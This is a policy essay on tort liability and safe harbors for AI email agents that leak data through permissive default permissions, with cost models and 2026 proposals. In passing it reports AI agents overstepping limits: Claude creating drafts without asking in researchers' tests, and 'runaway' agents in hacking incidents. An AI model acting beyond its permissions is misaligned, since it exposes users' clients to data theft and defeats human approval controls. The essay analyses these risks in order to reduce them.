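No American statute says what permissions an agent may have by default, so the client might try to rely on section 5 of the FTC Act. Courts disagree about whether this is allowed. In the *Equifax* data breach litigation (2019), a federal judge in Georgia allowed a negligence per se claim based on section 5. The same year, in the *SuperValu* litigation, a federal appeals court applying Illinois law refused to let a data breach victim use the section, because Congress had given only the FTC the power to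 enforce it.

The Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't be an "applicable" regulation for an assistant sold in Ohio. But if the platform ships a stricter default in Europe to comply with the Act, an American client could cite the European version as a reasonable alternative design. The platform would have trouble arguing that this version is impractical because it would already be selling it to thousands of European firms.

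In Europe, a product that breaks the Act can be presumed defective under the new Product Liability Directive, but that directive doesn't compensate for a leak. Victims might be able to claim compensation under German negligence law if a court decided that the Act's security requirements are a law meant to protect victims. That would help most where the software's maker never handled the data and so owes nothing under the GDPR. No court has decided this, and the Act's text doesn't create a right to compensation.

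Compliance rarely gives a manufacturer a full defense, as the truck dealer in *Mariani* found. In Texas, though, a manufacturer is presumed not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk that caused the harm. The claimant can rebut that presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate. No such federal standard exists for agent permissions. Under the EU directive, compliance is a defense only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. No law requires an assistant to email strangers without approval, so the defense wouldn't cover a default that allows it.

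Guidance carries less legal weight than a regulation but can be useful evidence. The six agencies' guide shows that the danger was well known by May 2026 and that security experts considered requiring approval for outgoing data a workable precaution. It doesn't prove that the precaution was worth the burden for a particular product. The guide's statement that it isn't legal advice also makes it harder to argue that the agencies meant to define a legal duty.

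The platform could cite the same guide against the firm, which accepted broad access despite the agencies' warning. Jurors might find that persuasive if the firm had a security team, but it would be less persuasive against a two-person business that had never heard of the guide, especially since the platform surely knew about it.

Competitors' equally permissive defaults aren't a full defense to a negligence claim either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

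### Should meeting a standard protect a platform?

A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if the company meets a set standard. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business that reasonably follows a recognized security framework, such as NIST's, has a defense to tort claims that poor security caused a breach. The law covers any business that handles personal information, so both the platform and the firm in the email example could use it. The firm's clients might then be unable to recover from either.

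The US government's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed a law that would make companies liable for insecure software and stop them from disclaiming that liability by contract. A safe harbor would protect companies that followed secure development practices. Congress hasn't passed such a law.

AI bills vary in what a company must do to earn protection from liability. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defense against claims for injury and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their AI. Most claims over a leaked list involve neither kind of harm, so the bill wouldn't have affected them. The federal RISE Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as lawyers and doctors use their AI to serve clients, if the developer publishes documentation about the model. If the firm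 in the example were a law office, its clients might lose their claim against the platform because it had published documents they had never seen.

The main argument for a safe harbor is certainty. A platform that doesn't know what a jury will consider reasonable may ignore the risk or add permission prompts that irritate customers without protecting them. With a clear standard, it would know what to build. This would also help startups that can't afford years of litigation. The Ohio law shows that legislators can create a safe harbor without inventing a new standard themselves.

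But a standard that covers only a company's procedures could protect a dangerous default. A platform could review its code, test its model, train its engineers and still decide to let the assistant email anyone. ServiceNow chose its three defaults deliberately, so better procedures for finding bugs might not have changed them. In 2024, the legal scholar Jim Dempsey proposed setting a minimum for liability with a list of specific features that no product should have. A company that avoided those features and followed good development practices could earn protection from claims over less obvious flaws. The list could include an agent's power to send private data anywhere without approval.

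A safe-harbor test should examine how the software behaves under its default settings. A certificate based on a settings page would have missed the drafts that Claude created without asking in Michael and Roesner's tests. Certificates should also expire, because attackers adapt and platforms change their models often. The Cyber Resilience Act's presumption of compliance for companies that follow recognized standards could also become outdated if standards bodies take years to revise those standards.

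Even a good standard won't stop every leak. In the earlier worked example, the safer default still left 100 leaks a year across the platform's customers, with $4 million in losses. Full immunity would leave those losses with the firms and their clients and give the platform less reason to reduce leaks further.

A rebuttable presumption, like the one in Texas, would be a better compromise. A platform that met the standard would start with an advantage in court, which a client could overcome by showing that the standard was out of date or that the platform knew of a danger the standard didn't cover. The presumption should also end if the platform learns that attackers are stealing data through a certified default and doesn't change the default within a reasonable time.

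## How would each liability rule change what platforms ship?

A liability rule prevents leaks only if it changes what a platform ships, and a platform chooses its defaults largely by comparing costs. Economic models of how liability rules affect that comparison suggest that the choice between strict liability and negligence may matter less than how much of the loss victims recover.

### The cheapest cost avoider

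In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

In the email example, the platform could change the default for all 100,000 firms with $1 million of engineering, or $10 per firm. If each owner instead spent an hour learning about the risk and finding the setting, the total cost would be $3 million at $30 an hour. Owners who had never heard of the risk would do nothing, and the clients can't change the setting. So the platform is the cheapest cost avoider for the default, although a firm that writes to strangers all day may be better placed to decide whether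 to loosen it.

The idea assumes that one party's precaution is enough to prevent the accident, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*. Preventing a leak often takes two parties, because a platform can add an approval prompt but an employee has to read it, so both need a reason to be careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to agents and warns that a party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. Its example is a supervisor who risks blame for approving an agent's last step, while the designer of the faulty component that caused the error risks nothing.

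*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that no jurisdiction has deliberately allocated liability for agents. Colorado has begun to do so. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law under which courts divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. But the law covers only discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system influenced, so it wouldn't apply to the leaked list.

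### Care and activity levels

Shavell compares strict liability and negligence with a simple model. Suppose the platform spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of a leak that does harm *h*. The best level of spending minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm.

Under strict liability, the platform pays for both precautions and harm, so it chooses the level of precaution that minimizes their total cost. Under negligence, a court makes that level the standard of care. A platform that meets the standard pays only for precautions, while one that falls short also pays for the harm, so complying is cheaper. In theory, both rules produce the same precautions.

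Courts need much less information under strict liability because they only have to measure the harm. Under negligence, they must also work out the best precaution and find out what the platform did. Strict liability also gives platforms a reason to take precautions that a court can't easily observe, such as having engineers closely follow new attack techniques.

The rules also differ in how much risky activity they allow, a distinction Shavell (1980) developed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. In the worked example, the safer default still leaves 100 leaks a year, or $40 of expected losses per firm. Under negligence, a careful platform wouldn't pay for those leaks and could keep charging $240. Under strict liability, it would have to charge about $280. If $240 just covers the platform's other costs, a firm that values the assistant at $250 would buy it under negligence, even though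 the assistant costs society $280.

Full compensation can also make victims careless. Courts can counter this by awarding careless victims less, but Shavell shows that no rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both sides to the right level of activity. The better rule depends on whose activity matters more. The platform's activity clearly matters more for the clients' losses, since the clients dealt only with the firm. This is less clear for the firm's own losses, because the firm decides how much of its work to give the assistant.

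When losses occur even though everyone has been careful, tort law usually puts them all on one side. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) considers when splitting them would work better. Splitting might suit the 100 remaining leaks if the platform and the firm could each still help reduce them.

### Can buyers see the risk in a default?

Customers might push platforms toward safer defaults without lawsuits. After poisoned Tylenol capsules killed seven people in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses such cases to argue that manufacturers often already have enough reason to make safe products. If buyers understand that a $25 chainsaw guard prevents $100 of losses, the manufacturer will include it. Regulators add to this pressure.

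Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. For every dollar that reaches a victim of a product accident, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for product liability is weak where market forces and regulation are strong, which they think is true of many widely sold products.

They also explain when market forces fail. Customers react less to losses that are small, rare, delayed, hidden or hard to trace to a product. A leak through a permissive default fits most of that description. In the example, the average firm would use the assistant for 200 years before suffering a leak. Copying a client list leaves the original in place, and a client who suffers fraud months later may not know which company leaked the details.

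Reporters and security researchers publicize flaws in well-known agents, the kind of pressure Polinsky and Shavell have in mind. But a buyer can't learn from news about one product which permissions another ships with. Few platforms publish their test results, and even a settings page can be misleading. Regulation is also weak here, since Europe's rule on secure defaults generally doesn't cover an assistant that customers use only in a browser.

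Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for making companies liable is stronger when the victims are strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because strangers can't punish a company by shopping elsewhere. Like those strangers, the firm's clients never chose the product that harmed them, in this case the assistant. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument against product liability and reject the firm's claim, but still support the clients' claim.

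In their reply, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reject the argument more broadly. They defend product liability partly because it lets an injured person hold a wrongdoer to account. Polinsky and Shavell expressly leave fairness out of their calculation, so the two sides disagree partly about what tort law is for, and better accident data wouldn't settle that.

### What the email platform would do

The safer default would cost the platform $1.24 million a year. Engineering accounts for $1 million, and the other $240,000 is subscription revenue lost when 1,000 firms cancel over the extra clicks. The safer default would cut losses to firms and their clients from $20 million to $4 million.

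The cancellations suggest that buyers notice the clicks but not the risk. If a firm bears half of each loss and its clients bear the other half, the safer default would save the firm $80 a year in expected losses. It would cost the firm only $21 in fees and employees' time, even if the platform passed on the engineering cost, so most well-informed firms would want it.

Without liability, the platform would switch only if the permissive default drove away enough customers. It would have to lose about 5,170 firms a year, at $240 each, to justify spending $1.24 million. Only 500 firms a year suffer a leak, so more than ten firms would have to leave for each leak.

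Now suppose some victims claim and win, so the platform pays a share of the losses. Under pure strict liability, it pays that share for every leak, whichever default it ships. The safer default prevents $16 million of losses, so it saves the platform money once the share exceeds 7.75% ($1.24 million ÷ $16 million). Under negligence, a platform that ships the safer default has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining leaks. Switching therefore removes its liability for the whole $20 million, which lowers the threshold to 6.2% ($1.24 million ÷ $20 million).

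The table includes the cost of the safer default in the platform's bill. The two middle rows assume that victims recover everything.

| Rule | Annual bill with permissive default | Annual bill with safer default | When the platform switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $1.24 million | Only if enough customers would leave |
| Strict liability | $20 million | $5.24 million | Victims recover more than 7.75% of losses |
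| Negligence | $20 million | $1.24 million | Victims recover more than 6.2% of losses |
| Only firms can claim, up to one year's fees | $120,000 | $1.264 million | Never |

Negligence has the lower threshold only if courts judge the default correctly. If victims have an even chance of proving that the permissive default was careless, the threshold doubles to 12.4%. An American design defect claim would often work like negligence, because the victim must prove the defect.

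Both thresholds look low, but actual recoveries could fall below them. In the earlier American example, clients lost $20,000 per leak, including $8,000 to fraud. If a fifth of that fraud happened in states that allow recovery, and half of those victims claimed and won, the platform would pay $800 per leak. That is 2% of the $40,000 loss, so neither rule would change the default. A legislature that replaced negligence with strict liability but kept the economic loss rule might change very little.

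A liability cap has a similar effect. With a cap of one year's fees, the platform would owe the firms at most $120,000 under the permissive default and $24,000 under the safer one. It wouldn't spend $1.24 million on the safer default to save $96,000. The cap doesn't bind the clients, so their claims could still change the result, but only if they recovered more than 14.3% of their own losses under strict liability, or 11.2% under negligence.

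Legal costs make a platform more cautious. If it spent 50 cents on lawyers for every dollar it paid victims, the original thresholds would fall to about 5.2% and 4.1%. Society bears those costs too, as Polinsky and Shavell emphasize. Suppose strict liability led the platform to adopt the safer default and compensate victims for all $4 million of remaining losses, and legal expenses added about $4 million. Society would still be almost $10 million a year better off after paying those expenses and the cost of the default, including employees' time. On these figures, Polinsky and Shavell's objection holds only if the platform would have changed the default anyway.

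### Evidence from other industries

The studies that Polinsky and Shavell review found little sign that lawsuits made products safer. Liability costs for makers of small aircraft rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than before. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s, and the vaccine didn't change. In five case studies of car safety, the researcher found that liability was never necessary for an improvement, though it might have made some happen sooner.

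These results may not carry over to agents. As Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge, buyers and regulators probably watch these three industries more closely than most. Pilots have an obvious reason to study an aircraft's safety record, but few small firms study an email assistant's permissions. A vaccine maker may also have no safer version to sell, whereas many agent products could ship a safer default by changing a setting they already have.

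Liability could also discourage useful products. In a 1993 study, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared manufacturers with different liability costs. At low to moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more product innovation, and at the sample's average they increased research intensity by about 15%. At very high levels the effect turned negative, plausibly because companies redesign their products when liability is moderate but abandon them when it is enormous. The study predates modern software, so it offers little guidance on how much liability would start to reduce innovation at an agent platform.

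Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a clearer harm when liability threatened suppliers. After lawsuits over failed jaw implants, DuPont and other companies stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, even though DuPont had won in court. Implant patenting then fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting most suppliers of these materials.

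Model developers could react the same way. They earn a small fee for processing an email and can't see every permission a platform gives their model. If courts held them liable for each platform's defaults, some might stop renting models to platforms that handle private mail. That risk is a good reason to hold the company that set the permission liable.

### When Microsoft changed its defaults

Office macros are probably the closest comparison to a safer agent default. Macros are small programs inside documents, and criminals have long used them to install malware. For years, Office displayed a warning with a button that enabled the macro, so attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to click it. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and no longer let users enable them by clicking a button in the warning.

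The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros in email campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Part of that drop came before the new default reached most users, so attackers probably reacted to the announcement and to an earlier restriction on an older type of macro. Many switched to other file types, so total harm fell by less than 66%. Attackers might similarly look for another way to extract data if an assistant could no longer email strangers.

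Customers also complained, and Microsoft paused the change in July 2022 before resuming it later that month. An agent platform would face the same pressure from firms that notice a new restriction and don't know what it prevents.

A similar change to login security seems to have worked well. Since October 2019, Microsoft has turned on basic protections for new business customers, including a second login step. It reported in 2022 that organizations with these settings suffered 80% less account compromise than its customers overall, though the comparison may exaggerate the benefit because newer organizations could differ from older ones in other ways. Microsoft also reported that most organizations left the settings on, which suggests that many customers will accept a safer default if it doesn't interfere much with their work.

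No court forced Microsoft to make either change, so both support the view that reputation and customer demand can be enough. But these pressures can be slow to work. Microsoft did not block macros from the internet until 23 years after the Melissa macro virus spread around the world in 1999.

### Prompts, blame and missing features

A platform can reduce its own liability without doing much to protect data, most easily by adding approval prompts. Under a negligence rule, the platform can use an employee's approval as evidence against the firm, even if the prompt rarely stops an attack. At the 86% approval rate from Anthropic's experiment, a prompt would prevent only $2.8 million of the example's $20 million in losses, while a strict limit on new addresses would prevent $16 million.

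Strict liability to the clients would reduce this temptation, because the platform would owe them the same amount whether or not the employee clicked. Prompts would benefit the platform only by preventing leaks, so it would have a reason to test them and replace those that don't work.

Software makers have had to fix bad approval prompts before. Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, asked for permission so often that users complained, and Microsoft reduced the number of prompts in the next version. Later, attackers exploited approval fatigue by sending repeated login requests until someone tapped "approve". In 2023 Microsoft began requiring users to approve a login by typing the number shown on the login screen, which is much harder to do without thinking.

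A platform could also move the choice to a setup screen with a large "Allow everything" button. The firm would technically have chosen the permission, but most owners would still click the button. Juries may limit how much this protects the platform. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites an earlier study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on victims in states where doing so would end the claim. Those states may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that a recorded click may not defeat a sympathetic firm's claim.

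The platform might instead withdraw unattended sending. That would help firms that rarely use it but hurt a sales team that saves thousands of dollars a year with it. Under strict liability, the platform could charge for the risk, and a sales team could still buy the feature. The permissive default causes $200 of expected losses per firm, so a version with unattended sending might cost $440 a year instead of $240, plus something for legal costs.

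The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* describes this kind of price increase as an insurance policy that customers buy along with the product. Customers benefit only if the extra safety is worth more to them than it costs. This test is fair for the firm, but it leaves out the clients, who receive much of the protection without paying for the subscription.

### Small and open-source makers

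Liability has less effect on a company that can't pay the damages. Suppose a startup with $1 million in assets has the same 100,000 customers. Even if strict liability made it responsible for all $20 million of losses, it could lose only its $1 million, which is less than the safer default costs. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers checked the default and charged more for a permissive one.

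Safety also costs more per customer on a smaller platform. If the engineering still cost $1 million, a platform with 1,000 customers would have to spend $1,000 per customer to save each one and its clients $160. A court applying negligence would probably excuse that platform, while strict liability would make it pay for every leak. The cost might be much lower for a product that already has the setting. Still, Dickinson's warning about technology-specific laws deserves some weight if a legislature requires a particular safeguard.

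Strict liability would also be hard on open-source makers, who often charge nothing. OpenClaw is free, so its developers can't cover expected losses through its price, and they may not know who uses it. Volunteers facing strict liability might stop publishing agents, or publish anonymously, which would make security fixes harder to coordinate. The summary of *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) lists harm to open-source development among the rule's possible drawbacks.

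One solution is to make a company liable when it sells the free software or runs it for customers. The company earns money from the agent, can buy insurance and can change the default before customers receive the agent. Europe's product liability rules already take roughly this approach. This solution wouldn't help someone whose data leaks from an agent that a hobbyist runs at home, because the hobbyist may have no money and the developers wouldn't be liable.

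Full immunity would also remove one reason for open-source projects to ship careful defaults, and many of these projects have more users than commercial products. A narrower exemption could protect volunteers who describe their defaults accurately and fix known problems, but not those who conceal a danger. Volunteers could comply with little effort or expense, though the exemption would help victims less than a duty to compensate them.

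### The 2026 proposals

Anthropic, which builds AI agents, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, challenged AI labs in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (September 2026) to propose a realistic framework for legal accountability instead of writing more letters about what others should do.

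#### Strict liability

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026), Duke law professor Keith Porcaro argues that courts should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, like dynamite or nuclear waste. The law uses this term for activities that remain seriously risky even when everyone takes reasonable care, and Porcaro argues that no one can fully remove the risk that advanced models pose to digital infrastructure. Under this rule, a court could hold the company hosting a model and the model's user jointly liable without studying the latest research to decide what a careful design looks like.

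Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm, not stolen data, and suggests that state legislatures could extend it. Courts also usually require the activity to be uncommon, which would be hard to show for an assistant with 100,000 business customers. Shavell (2018) criticizes that requirement in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* for exempting dangerous activities from strict liability just because they are common.

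The comparison with dynamite fits OpenAI's runaway agents better than it fits the email assistant. A blasting company can't make explosives harmless, but a platform can prevent most leaks by stopping its assistant from writing to unapproved addresses. If the small firm counted as a "user" of the model, joint liability would also expose it to its clients' whole loss, however careful it had been.

Kahn reports growing support for strict liability after a series of incidents with AI agents. Several senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Kahn lists possible drawbacks, including that strict liability might not work and that it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A model developer that had to pay for other companies' mistakes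 might prefer to build the email assistant itself. That could improve security because one company would control both the model and its permissions, but it would leave customers with fewer choices.

Yao takes a position between strict liability and negligence. Courts would apply strict or product liability when an agent worked purely as a tool, and would examine fault when the harm came from a longer interaction in which the user gave the agent authority. Yao also accepts that strict liability serves victims better when no evidence of the interaction survives. Requesting a single summary looks more like using a tool, so this approach would probably favor the clients.

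#### Negligence with a safe harbor

Another proposal keeps negligence and adds a safe harbor. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that industry standards for adversarial testing, risk analysis and outside audits are already emerging, and that following them could help developers defend themselves. It also predicts that developers will argue that agents are useful enough to justify even large risks, but agents would keep most of that usefulness under stricter permission defaults.

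What platforms ship would depend on what the standard requires. If a safe harbor required $500,000 of testing and audits but had no requirement for permissions, the platform would do the testing and audits and keep the permissive default, because the safer default costs more than twice as much. If the standard required approval for new addresses, the platform would ship with that approval step whenever its expected liability exceeded $1.24 million.

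#### Deployer responsibility

The argument for holding the deployer liable is that it knows its data and decides whether to connect the agent. A bank with a security team can demand a safer default, test it and refuse to buy an assistant that lacks it. If enough large customers did this, platforms might ship the safer default to everyone.

Small firms can't put the same pressure on platforms. Each firm would bear $200 of expected losses a year on a $240 subscription, but it would have to know this before it could bargain or leave. Until firms learned about the risk, the platform's calculation would be the same as with no liability. Deployer responsibility would work better if platforms had to disclose leak rates and explain their defaults before a sale.

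#### Each party secures what it controls

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, asks governments to require model developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This is consistent with Shavell's model, in which no single party should bear the whole burden when several could prevent an attack. But the proposal only covers security requirements, so courts would still need a rule for compensating victims.

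The effect depends on what "control" means. OpenAI defines "deployer" much as the Frontier Model Forum does, so the email platform would have to secure the default it chose. But the firm can change that setting after buying the assistant, and the platform could argue that control passed to the firm at that point. If regulators agreed, the platform could leave the permissive default on and still say it had secured its part of the system. A rule that made whoever ships the initial settings responsible for them would prevent this.

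#### Insurance and regulation

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that frontier AI companies insure one another. Because each company's money would be at risk when another failed, the shared insurer would enforce standards and review incidents. It could also ask for safer permission defaults, but only if leaks cost its members money. If liability caps and the economic loss rule shield platforms from most claims, the insurer would have little reason to check those defaults.

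Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to treating it as a reason not to regulate. The email example partly supports this objection. At a 2% recovery rate, even strict liability leaves the permissive default in place, while a regulator could require approval for new addresses before anyone files a claim. But the regulator would have to choose a rule that suits both sales teams and support agents, whereas liability would let each platform decide how to reduce its own losses.
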